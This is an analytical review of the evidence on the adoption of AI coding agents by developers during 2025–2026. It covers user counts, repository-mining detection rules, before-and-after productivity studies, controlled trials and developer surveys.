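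The same problem came up in July. The reported number of Codex users passed 8 million within days of the release of another model, GPT-5.6, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. On the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. The 8 million includes users of ChatGPT Work, so it isn't comparable with the 5 million in June. The model-driven hypothesis predicts a surge after a new model, and the foundation hypothesis predicts one after an agent appears in a popular chat product. Because OpenAI did both at once, the July surge doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

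Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable count. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites an outside estimate that Claude Code has about as many users as Codex had in June. Huxiu reports that Codex had less than a quarter as many users as Claude Code in the first three months of 2026. If Codex had 600,000 users, Claude Code would have had more than 2.4 million.

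Xia and Miller cite GitHub's report that more than a million open-source repositories used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that customers' use of credits on GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Customers spend these credits as they use the features, so the increase could come from more users or from the same users giving agents longer tasks.

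| Product | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot preview | June 2022 | More than 1.2 million | Everyone who had used it in a year |
| Codex | Early 2026 | About 600,000 | Weekly users |
| Codex | June 2026 | More than 5 million | Weekly users, about 20% of them not developers |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | More than 8 million | Weekly users of either product |
| Claude Code | Mid-2026 | About 5 million | Outside estimate |

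Adding these numbers would count many people two or three times, since a developer can use Copilot at work and Codex and Claude Code at home. The counts show that agents had millions of users by mid-2026, more than Copilot's autocomplete attracted in its first year. Unlike most programmers in 2021, those in 2026 had already heard of AI coding tools, so the earlier assistants may have contributed to the agents' faster growth.

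### How researchers detect agents

Outsiders can check the vendors' claims against public repositories. Agents often leave their names in the projects they work on, and Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 rules for recognising 63 agents and related tools.

| Type of trace | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File | 93 | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code |
| Author or co-author of a commit | 79 | A line naming Claude as co-author |
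| Branch name | 20 | A name that begins with "copilot/" |
| Label on a pull request | 4 | "codex" |

They also checked each project's .gitignore file, which lists files that Git should leave out of the repository. A developer who lists CLAUDE.md there probably has a file of instructions, even though it isn't public.

To test the rules, two of the researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that the rules had flagged. They found eight clear mistakes among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, along with a few dozen borderline cases. They had already dropped a rule for CONVENTIONS.md, a file some people write for the agent Aider, because many projects use the same name for advice to human contributors. The rules are nearly always right when they detect an agent, but it is much harder to know how many agents they miss.

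Different agents leave different traces, so a search for only one kind of trace can make a widely used agent look almost unused. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports GitHub searches from October 2025. They found 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's usual email address for Claude, but only 305 with the address for Codex. They also found 2.1 million branches named after Codex, but only about 20,700 named after Claude.

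*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, criticises earlier studies for relying on a single kind of trace without establishing how much agent use they missed. This applies less to Robbes and colleagues, who combined several kinds of trace but still had to guess at the agent use that left none.

### From a low estimate to a high one

In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues applied their rules to 128,018 GitHub projects, excluding forks. Each project had at least 10 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had been active in the three months before sampling. They then produced two estimates.

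1. They found files for agents, or mentions of such files in .gitignore, in 15,467 projects, or 12.08%.
2. Among the 112,551 remaining projects, 12,951 had commits or pull requests that identified an agent. Adding these gives 28,418 projects, or 22.20%, which is the low estimate.
3. Of the 15,467 projects with files, only 61.03% also had identifiable commits. The researchers supposed that the same was true of projects without files, so that the 12,951 they had found were 61.03% of the real number. That gives about 21,220.
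4. Adding 21,220 to 15,467 gives about 36,687 projects, or 28.66%, which is the high estimate.

The third step is the weak one, and Robbes and colleagues call the result a very rough approximation. Developers who keep agent files out of their repositories may also be more likely to switch off the co-author line, in which case the true figure could be above 28.66%. But some projects with an agent file and no identifiable agent commits may not be using an agent at all, in which case 61.03% would be too low and the estimate too high.

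Some of the files could come from the assistant phase. The rules include copilot-instructions.md, which Copilot's chat assistant also reads, so a team could have written one for chat and never used an agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, acknowledges that the presence of a file doesn't prove use. The census also measures trends only among files that still exist, so it would miss a project that tried an agent in 2025 and then deleted its instructions.

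Robbes and colleagues have stronger evidence on timing. They started their count in January 2025 because they had found very little in earlier runs that included 2024. Adoption grew rapidly from March 2025, the month after Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Copilot's agent mode appeared. Since the model and the products arrived together, the date can't show which mattered more. A second acceleration in early 2026 is more informative, because agents were by then an established kind of product and the main change was better models, although it coincided with the release of the Codex desktop app.

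### New projects and old ones

The same team repeated the analysis in April 2026 with projects created after August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 71.83–76.15% of 12,794 newer projects had adopted agents, compared with 26.46–32.89% of the older ones. The low estimate for older projects had risen by more than four percentage points in about six weeks.

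Agents were also named on a larger share of commits in newer projects. Among projects with agent files in the repository, 41.2% of the newer ones had agents named on more than a fifth of their commits since adoption, compared with 21.1% of the older ones.

Part of this difference may come from the selection criteria. A new project had only a few months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, and agents make both much easier. As an invented and rather extreme example, suppose people start 1,000 projects and use agents in 200 of them. If half of the agent projects reach the threshold but only 5% of the others do, the sample will contain 100 agent projects and 40 others. Agent projects would then make up 71% of the sample but only 20% of all new projects.

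Robbes and colleagues accept that their thresholds may favour projects with agents, but they find the result striking even if it applies only to the most active new projects. Many of the newer projects were also about AI agents, and developers of such projects are unusually likely to use agents themselves. During the study, one person created more repositories with traces of agents than Microsoft did.

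Undetected agent activity, however, lowers the estimate. The median commit attributed to a human author added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. Robbes and colleagues think such an increase is implausible unless agents wrote many of the commits without being named. This seems likely, though people also tend to add code in larger pieces when starting a project than when maintaining one.

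The gap between older and newer projects is weak evidence that earlier tools delayed the adoption of agents, because a project's age doesn't show whether its developers had used an assistant. The same person may maintain an eight-year-old library by hand and build a new app with Claude Code, having used Copilot for both. Older projects have other reasons to be cautious, such as strict rules for contributors and many users who would notice a mistake.

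In the February study, 6.94% of the smallest projects by lines of code had agent files, compared with 15.91% of the largest, so agents seem to have spread well beyond small experiments. The higher rate may partly reflect that large projects have more contributors, any one of whom can add a file.

### How much adopters used agents

A project counts as an adopter after a single file or commit, and many adopters did little more than that. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code made in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. The median repository had only one or two. A few very active repositories raised the averages, particularly among projects with five contributors or fewer, where the mean was 50.2.

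Usually only a small part of a team was involved with an agent's pull requests. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had reviewed, commented on, added code to or merged one. In 79% of the pull requests, a single person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code alongside it.

Raida finds that participation was much higher in small projects, partly because one enthusiast makes up half of a team of two but 1% of a team of a hundred. The study also counts everyone who has ever contributed to the main version of a project, including people who may have left years ago, which lowers the share in large, old projects. Even so, the study shows why a 22% adoption rate among projects doesn't mean that 22% of developers use agents.

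The data cover the three months in which OpenAI, GitHub and Google first offered background agents to the public, so low usage is unsurprising. The study included only repositories with at least one pull request from an agent, so it can't be used to estimate an adoption rate. It does show that most early adopters were trying agents out and hadn't yet given them much of their work.

Sustained use was also uncommon among early adopters in a later study by Xia and Miller. They started with 2,860 projects that had at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person. After removing a few with extremely high or low numbers of stars, they excluded 93% of the rest for lack of regular activity. To remain, a project needed at least 10 pull requests from agents and 10 from people, agent activity in at least three months, and a steady flow of commits. In the final 182 projects, about 7.5% of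 commits named an AI co-author. As in the other studies, unsigned AI work could make the real share higher.

Background agents can also run automatically, for example whenever someone opens a pull request. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the instructions that projects give to the testing service GitHub Actions. It found agents in a little over 6,000 of about 196,000 repositories, or 3%, so running them unattended as a regular job was still rare. Projects frequently removed the agents later, but the dataset doesn't establish whether they were dissatisfied or had moved the agents elsewhere.

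### What developers used before

None of these studies can reliably detect the use of completion tools, which is their most important gap for the three hypotheses. Accepted suggestions look like ordinary typing, so Robbes and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to tell from a repository whether anyone used such a tool. Some researchers have instead compared code from before and after Copilot's release, but that method can't separate the people who used Copilot from those who didn't.

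A CLAUDE.md file can show when a developer adopted a coding agent, but the repository may not show whether they had used autocomplete before. Suppose the file appears in two projects on the same day in March 2025, one by a developer who has used Copilot since 2021 and the other by someone who has never used an AI tool. The two repositories could look identical up to that day and for months afterwards. A researcher could date both adoptions precisely but could not tell whether earlier autocomplete use had made the first developer quicker or slower to try an agent.

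Code copied from a chatbot is nearly as hard to detect, unless the developer mentions it. Repositories also can't show whether people stopped using autocomplete, so the public can't check Cursor's claim that most of its users have abandoned Tab. Vendors' own records and surveys of developers could provide some of the missing information.

The closest these studies come to a history of earlier tools is the choice of agent. Robbes and colleagues found Claude Code only about 6% ahead of Copilot in older projects, but three times as common in newer ones. This is consistent with existing customers helping Copilot's agent in older projects but mattering less in new ones. However, some of the Copilot files in older projects may have been there for chat, and the newer sample includes many people who build tools for agents, so existing customers may explain less of Copilot's stronger showing in older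 projects than the comparison suggests.

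## Before-and-after studies of developers and projects that adopted agents

Microsoft's records fill some gaps in public repository data, since they show when each customer subscribed to Copilot and which features they use. Demirer and colleagues combined some of these records with public data to compare developers' work before and after they adopted each kind of tool. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for open-source projects and for companies that use Cursor. These studies measure output, so they provide more evidence of what people gained from agents than of demand for them.

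### More than 100,000 developers

Demirer and colleagues first had to find when each developer adopted a tool. For autocomplete, they used Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when autocomplete was the only AI tool a subscription included. For synchronous agents, they used Microsoft's records of Copilot's agent mode and the date a developer first committed a CLAUDE.md file. For background agents, they used the first pull request that Copilot's agent or Codex opened for the developer.

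The researchers then paired each adopter with someone who was similarly active a year earlier and, as far as the records show, never adopted any of the tools. For a developer who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025, the match would be someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. The match had to have opened a pull request because people often try new tools when they are busy, and a comparison with idle developers would exaggerate the tool's effect. Using activity from a year earlier helps because a developer who shows no sign of using an agent in 2025 may be using one privately.

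Suppose the adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10, an increase of 150%, while her match went from 4 to 5, an increase of 25%. The estimated effect for this pair is the difference, 125% of her earlier output. The table shows the averages for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

| Tool | Year of adoption | Effect on commits | Running total | Effect on releases |
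|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 2022 | 36% | 36% | 10% |
| Synchronous agents | 2025 | 109% | 145% | 20% |
| Background agents | 2025 | 34% | 179% | No estimate |

Demirer and colleagues report cumulative effects of roughly 40%, 140% and 180%. Their estimate of the cumulative increase in releases, about 30%, covers only autocomplete and synchronous agents. They made no estimate for background agents, which can't release software directly, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study.

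The 36% comes from 14,026 developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other two effects come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers did not follow the same people from autocomplete to agents, although the word "cumulative" may give that impression.

The researchers added the effects together, which may overstate or understate the total. If autocomplete had already raised a developer's output by 36%, and an agent then raised it by a further 109%, she would produce 1.36 × 2.09 = 2.84 times as much as at the start, an increase of 184% rather than 145%. But if agents did less for people who already had autocomplete, the total could be below 145%. The paper doesn't separate agent adopters who had used autocomplete from those who hadn't, so its results can't show whether 145% is too high or too low.

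Some of the measured increase probably reflects the timing of adoption rather than the effect of the tools. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI. Commits were 14% higher after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, though that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They were 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, but Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run, may itself have made them more productive. Subtracting the whole Docker figure would still leave an increase of about 86% for synchronous agents, but only about 13% for autocomplete. The evidence for a large effect is therefore much stronger for agents, although field experiments have also found that autocomplete increased output.

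### Developers who used both kinds of agent

Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that developers used synchronous agents about five times as much after adopting a background agent. Only a small share used background agents alone.

The estimate for synchronous agents relies on this finding, which appears in a footnote. About four-fifths of the adoptions behind that estimate (98,516 of 121,048) were of a background agent. For these developers, Demirer and colleagues attribute the commits in the background agent's pull requests to that agent, and any rise in the developer's other commits to synchronous agents. Those other commits could also have risen because the background agent took over some chores and left the developer more time. The fivefold increase makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible, but Microsoft's usage records cover only Copilot, so they don't show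 how people who adopted Codex worked in OpenAI's own tools.

The increase also suggests that background agents did not replace synchronous ones, at least at first. A developer might leave small bugs to the background agent and keep the synchronous agent for work that needs her attention. But someone who has just become interested in agents, or has just started a large project, may begin using both more heavily at the same time, without either kind increasing demand for the other. Demirer and colleagues give no figure for similar developers who used only synchronous agents, and those developers' use was probably growing too. They also don't report how much people used synchronous agents initially, so a fivefold increase could mean going from 2 requests a week to 10 or from 100 to 500.

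We would know more about the assistant phase if we had a similar figure for autocomplete. Microsoft's records counted every Copilot subscriber's autocomplete requests from April to December 2025, so the researchers could have checked whether people used autocomplete less after adopting an agent. Neither the paper nor its appendices report this. They also don't report how long people had used autocomplete before they first tried an agent, which would be more relevant to whether autocomplete had delayed them in trying one.

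### Adoption dates and model releases

The number of developers adopting Claude Code each week rose sharply around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Claude Code had already been available for three months, so this is fairly good evidence for the model-driven hypothesis. But a major model release also brings publicity, and a popular new product may spread faster after its first few months regardless. The adoption dates, which come from commits of CLAUDE.md files, are approximate because a developer may use Claude Code for weeks before committing one. Demirer and colleagues searched for these files only in repositories whose owners joined GitHub before 2020, so the pattern may be different for newer programmers.

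Codex adoption fits the model-driven hypothesis less well. It jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI gave its agents internet access without changing the model. The number of new adopters per week then stayed roughly level until the end of the year, even though OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in those months. The June jump came less than three weeks after Codex launched, so some of it may have been the ordinary early growth of a new product.

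GitHub launched Copilot's background agent in the same week as Codex, but the agent's adoption accelerated only in late summer and autumn, even though GitHub already had many Copilot customers. Demirer and colleagues could not compare the timing of adoption with model releases because GitHub had not disclosed which model versions the agent used. They also left out the adoption dates for Copilot's autocomplete and agent mode, calling those dates sensitive. The dates would have been especially useful because many people who used agent mode had probably used autocomplete in the same product.

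Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so the group stayed fixed while the models changed. The increase in their commits shrank and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who adopted Copilot's autocomplete in mid-2022 showed no such rise over the following months, and GitHub didn't update Copilot's model in that time. The later gains from Claude Code therefore seem to be due more to better models than to practice.

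Better models also seem to lead existing users to ask for more. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi in which Cursor users sent agents 44% more messages a week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, mostly because of more complex tasks. Message counts reflect demand more directly than commits do, but the study covers only people who had already chosen to use an agent.

GitHub-wide totals also suggest that agents met a need that assistants had not met. The number of pull requests merged each month grew roughly linearly from 2019 through 2024, as did the number of new repositories. Copilot and ChatGPT arrived during those years without visibly changing the trend. Both counts accelerated in early 2025, when agents began to spread. Some of the additional pull requests may have had little value, but programmers were clearly using agents for a lot of work that assistants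 hadn't led them to do.

### Projects that already had an AI editor

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) examined whether earlier AI tools affect what a project gains from agents. The study covered GitHub projects with at least 10 stars and at least 10 pull requests from agents such as Codex and Devin, and dated adoption to the month of the first such pull request. Some projects had shown signs of an AI editor before that date, and others never showed any. The study compared each group with similar projects that had the same history of AI editors but no agent pull requests at the time.

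| | Agents first | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 606 | 73 |
| Change in commits | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Approximate 95% range for commits | +23% to +51% | −14% to +23% |
| Change in lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% |
| Median stars | 68 | 423 |
| Median pull requests | 122 | 740 |
| Median pull requests from agents | 28 | 37 |

The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. The 3.1% increase is not statistically significant, and its range extends from a moderate loss to a gain of nearly a quarter. The gap between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance. If agents had the same effect in both groups and the two estimates were independent, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

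Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap as diminishing returns. They think projects with AI editors had already made the easier gains, and that the time needed to review and coordinate agents' work probably limited further gains. Commits in these projects rose for the first few months but were about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month after adoption. Because the data end in November 2025, the sixth-month estimate covers only projects that adopted agents by May and may not apply to later adopters.

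The main difficulty is how the researchers identified earlier AI use. For each month, they searched the project for configuration files associated with Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf, such as a set of Cursor rules. They put a project in the editor-first group if such files appeared before its first agent pull request, and in the agents-first group if none appeared at any point in the study.

Autocomplete leaves no such trace, so a team in the agents-first group could have used Copilot's suggestions every day since 2022. If the group includes many experienced assistant users, which it may, the 36.3% gain is partly a gain over work already done with assistants.

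The editor-first label is also doubtful. Most projects in both groups adopted agents in the spring or early summer of 2025, when Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf already had agents. Suppose a team added Cursor rules in March, used Cursor's agent throughout the spring and merged its first pull request from Codex in June. It would count as having moved from an AI editor to agents, even though it had moved from one kind of agent to another. A small gain for such a team would suggest that background agents added little to synchronous ones, but it wouldn't show how much agents added to autocomplete and chat.

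The grouping rules also exclude any project that adopted an agent in May and added Cursor rules in August, because it fits neither group. The agents-first group therefore includes only projects that still had no sign of an AI editor months after adopting agents, and these projects may be unusual in other ways.

The comparison groups create further problems. The 117 editor-first projects had only 73 comparison projects, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result. In the editor-first group, a measure of how hard code is to follow was already significantly higher than expected two months before the projects adopted agents, and warnings from automated code checks showed some early differences too. Agarwal and colleagues call these differences concerning but see no sustained trend. They report no similar problem for commits, but the early differences still suggest that the matching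 left out some relevant factors.

### Cursor makes its agent the default

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users before and after Cursor made its agent the default mode. Schulz (2025) summarised the results on Cursor's website in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Organisations that had used Cursor since before the agent came out merged 39% more pull requests after the change, relative to the trend at organisations that weren't using Cursor.

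All the organisations in the first group already had an AI editor, so the result suggests that assistant users can gain a lot from agents. Cursor chose the date of the change, so the timing did not depend on how busy each organisation was. The average number of lines and files in a merged pull request didn't change significantly, so developers don't seem to have simply split the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted didn't change significantly either.

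However, the organisations had chosen to use Cursor, and early buyers of an AI editor may have been growing faster than others. Comparing them with Cursor customers who kept the old default would have controlled for this better. Improvements to the models or to other parts of Cursor over the same months could also account for some of the 39%.

A change of default is weak evidence of demand, since some developers will have used the agent only because it was the first thing they saw. It does show that Cursor, like GitHub, could put an agent in front of all its existing users at once.

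Schulz reports that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. With each standard deviation of additional experience, the acceptance rate for agents' code rose by about 6% relative to the average. RDEL's newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that experienced developers were also more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for code, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience. Knowing how to describe a task seems to help with agents, and years of ordinary programming may teach this better than using autocomplete does. But juniors and seniors probably gave the tools different work, and acceptance rates don't measure how good the results were.

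RDEL also reports that 76% of the agent users were software engineers. The rest included designers. People who don't normally write code have little use for autocomplete, so some of the demand for agents probably came from people whose needs autocomplete couldn't meet.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies by Demirer and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues measured different things, and the Cursor study differs from both, so their results are not directly comparable. The first appears to show that agents added far more than autocomplete had, while the second appears to show that agents added almost nothing where an AI tool was already in use.

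| | Demirer and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Sarkar, as summarised by Schulz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Individual developers | Open-source projects | Organisations |
| Compared with | Developers a year earlier | Projects in the same months | Organisations not using Cursor |
| Known about earlier AI use | Not reported for agent adopters | Files for AI editors | All had used Cursor |
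| Main result for agents | 109% more commits from synchronous agents | 36.3% more commits, or 3.1% after an AI editor | 39% more merged pull requests |

A developer's output can grow much more than her project's. If she doubles her commits from 10 to 20 a month in a team of two equally active people, the project's commits rise by 50%. In a team of 20, they rise by 5%. If she puts the additional work into a new project, the old one's commits don't change. Demirer and colleagues did find that developers worked on about 26% more repositories after adopting synchronous agents.

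Team size may explain much of the gap in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The editor-first projects were much busier, and agents had opened about 5% of all their pull requests, compared with about 17% in the agents-first projects, based on the averages in the paper. These totals include years before agents were available, but the editor-first projects were generally younger, so age doesn't explain their lower share. Even if each agent pull request had been equally useful in both groups, agents would have increased commits by a much smaller percentage in the editor-first group.

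The averages also weight busy developers differently. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to three had a large influence on the result. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. In a separate calculation using commit counts, the increase for the most active tenth was only about 12%. That is well within the range Agarwal and colleagues found for editor-first projects, where very active developers are also likely to work.

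The comparison groups in the two studies also had different tools. Demirer and colleagues compared people who adopted agents in 2025 with developers in 2024, before most of these agents existed. Agarwal and colleagues compared projects in the same months, and the comparison projects in the editor-first group also had files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf. Many developers on those projects could already use an agent inside the editor without it opening a pull request. The 3.1% may therefore measure the benefit of having two kinds of agent instead of one.

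Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 43% among people who adopted Copilot's agent mode and by 199% among those who adopted Claude Code. Diminishing returns are only one possible explanation for the gap. Copilot subscribers had autocomplete in the same product, so they might have had less left to gain. But people who adopted Claude Code could also have been using Copilot's autocomplete, and the researchers suggest that they may have been more sophisticated programmers who would benefit more from any tool. The paper is also unclear about when people adopted agent mode. The main text dates adoption from the first time someone used it, while the appendix dates it from their Copilot subscription. If the appendix is right, some of these people may have been new to Copilot rather than long-standing autocomplete users.

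The results don't necessarily conflict, because Demirer and colleagues didn't test whether earlier assistant users gained as much from agents as everyone else. Synchronous agents may have added a great deal beyond autocomplete and chat, as the Cursor study suggests, while background agents then added less to the output of large projects that already had synchronous ones. The available data fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between people who had used assistants and people who hadn't.

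### Smaller gains and lower demand

The 117 editor-first projects had a median of 37 agent pull requests, compared with 28 in the agents-first group, even though their commits increased much less. Smaller gains therefore don't necessarily mean lower demand for agents. But the study included only projects with at least 10 agent pull requests, so it can't show how many projects with AI editors tried an agent once and gave up, or never tried one.

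The adoption dates don't show an obvious delay either, since both groups mostly started within the same few months. This is only weak evidence against the substitution hypothesis, because the adopters could not include projects whose developers were still happy with their AI editor in November 2025 and that had no agent pull requests. An assistant might have delayed adoption longest in those projects.

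People may also want agents for reasons that commit counts don't measure. A team that does the same work in less time benefits even if its commits don't increase. In the editor-first projects, the share of lines that were comments rose by about 22% after adoption, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these teams used agents for documentation as well as code. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) argues that agents move developers away from implementing changes and towards deciding what to do. A developer who values that shift might keep using an agent even if it didn't increase her output.

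Microsoft's records would allow a better test of demand. Demirer and colleagues used them to identify 244,895 people who subscribed to Copilot between June and December 2022 and 22,007 who subscribed to GitHub Pro that year. Both groups were willing to pay GitHub for a tool, but only Copilot offered autocomplete. Researchers could compare when equally active developers from each group first used an agent in 2025. Copilot subscribers would start later under the substitution hypothesis, earlier under the foundation hypothesis, and at about the same time under the model-driven hypothesis. Some Pro subscribers will also have bought Copilot and would have to be left out. People who paid for an AI tool in 2022 were also probably more interested in AI from the start, so finding that they adopted agents later would be more informative than finding that they adopted them earlier.

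## Controlled experiments and developer surveys

Developers who adopt agents early differ from those who don't, which complicates every before-and-after study. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the tools, but then they can't observe what developers would have chosen or bought for themselves. Surveys record these choices, but they rely on respondents' memories, and the respondents may not be typical of developers.

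### The same developers with Copilot and with an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question. In April and May 2025, the researchers recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least weekly and had never used a coding agent. Most also had several years of professional programming experience. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order.

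Chen and colleagues used "Copilot" to mean completion and chat, and classed it as a tool that doesn't act on its own, although GitHub was rolling out Copilot's agent mode that April.

Each task was to analyse data from the web, add a feature to an existing project or fix a bug in one. Participants did the same type of task with both tools. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so participants had to contribute.

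| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

With 20 participants, the percentages correspond to about 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the average time for Copilot is based on very few people.

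Chen and colleagues also measured time differently for the two tools. They counted the whole session for Copilot, but only the gaps between the agent finishing and the participant sending the next message for OpenHands. The agent therefore saved time only for someone with something else to do while it ran, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

Much of OpenHands' advantage came from handling chores such as installing software. Both tools wrote most of the first draft, which Copilot users got from chat rather than completion. But Copilot users then had to install the right version of Python and other software themselves, which took one of them about eight minutes, while OpenHands did this without being asked.

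Participants in Chen and colleagues' study said OpenHands let them do things they couldn't have done before, and with less mental effort. But they were no more satisfied with it overall than with Copilot, and they tended to prefer Copilot for continued use.

One reason may be that participants had trouble following what the agent had done. Fifty-five percent said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. One participant had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another was surprised to receive ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each.

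This experiment is the best direct evidence for the substitution hypothesis. Participants leaned towards keeping Copilot, the assistant they knew, even though they had solved more than twice as many problems with the agent OpenHands. But they had used Copilot for months and OpenHands for 40 minutes, and their complaints were mostly about OpenHands. Programmers who had never used an assistant might have disliked OpenHands just as much, but the experiment didn't include any.

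Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. They had little reason to exaggerate the preference for Copilot, so that result is more convincing than it would be from a rival of All Hands AI. The productivity result deserves a little more caution.

### Earlier trials of autocomplete

Earlier experiments had given companies good reason to buy assistants. The largest of these pooled three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed American company, which gave Copilot to a random selection of 4,867 developers. Cui and colleagues estimated that those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, although the results for each company were imprecise.

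Buyers could expect a useful gain from Copilot based on this estimate, but it doesn't show how well agents work, because the study compared having Copilot with not having it. The estimate also makes the earlier break-even example more realistic. In that invented example, a chat assistant raised the success rate an agent needed from 25% to 37.5%. If developers complete 26% more tasks with a typical assistant, a 60-minute task takes about 48 minutes, and the required success rate rises only to about 31%.

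### METR's trials and the refusal to work without AI

In the first trial by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks between February and June 2025, in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomised tasks instead of people, allowing AI tools on some tasks and banning them on the rest. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) repeats these figures in its account of a second trial. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

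The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for those ten and 4% less for the 47 new participants, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part than before. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

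Some participants gave up pay to keep their AI tools. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR paid $50 an hour, so an issue like that would have earned the developer about $100 with AI and $1,000 without it. These refusals are a kind of market evidence of demand for the tools, which an experiment can't normally measure.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers, although its staff think higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers declined. Second, the ban covered all AI tools, so a developer who refused may have been unwilling to lose autocomplete, chat, an agent or all three. METR links the change to the spread of agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. It could test this by allowing autocomplete and chat on every task and banning only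 agents.

### The share of developers who use agents

The main surveys give very different answers, partly because they asked different questions.

| Survey | Dates | Responses | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | 29 May–23 June 2025 | 49,009 | Use of AI agents at work | 31% |
| Stack Overflow, short survey | Late April 2026 | About 1,100 | Use of AI agents at work | 59% |
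| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | More than 15,000 | Use of coding agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
| Stack Overflow, annual | 23 June–5 August 2026 | 30,903 | Use of coding assistants or agents at work | 65.9% |

Stack Overflow runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, and JetBrains makes code editors. ADTmag (2026) gives the dates and size of the 2025 survey. The 31% figure comes from Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools*, and the 59% figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The question was "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", and 37% of respondents said they used them daily.

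The latest annual survey is much larger than the April one but less useful here, because assistants and agents shared one answer option. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the question was "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" and people could tick several kinds of tool. Of the 17,464 people who answered, 65.9% ticked the shared option, a figure that would include someone who only accepts Copilot's completions.

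The 90% figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It includes anyone who uses a local or cloud agent at least weekly "in one form or another". The comparable figure in Stack Overflow's April survey is 50%, and the couple of months between the surveys can hardly explain the gap.

The samples probably explain some of it. Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Chen and colleagues note that developers now ask chat assistants questions they used to take to sites like Stack Overflow, so its surveys may miss some of the heaviest AI users. JetBrains set quotas by region and adjusted its results to avoid overrepresenting people familiar with its products, but it also sells coding agents. Many editors now put an agent in the same panel as chat, so some respondents may have counted chat as an agent.

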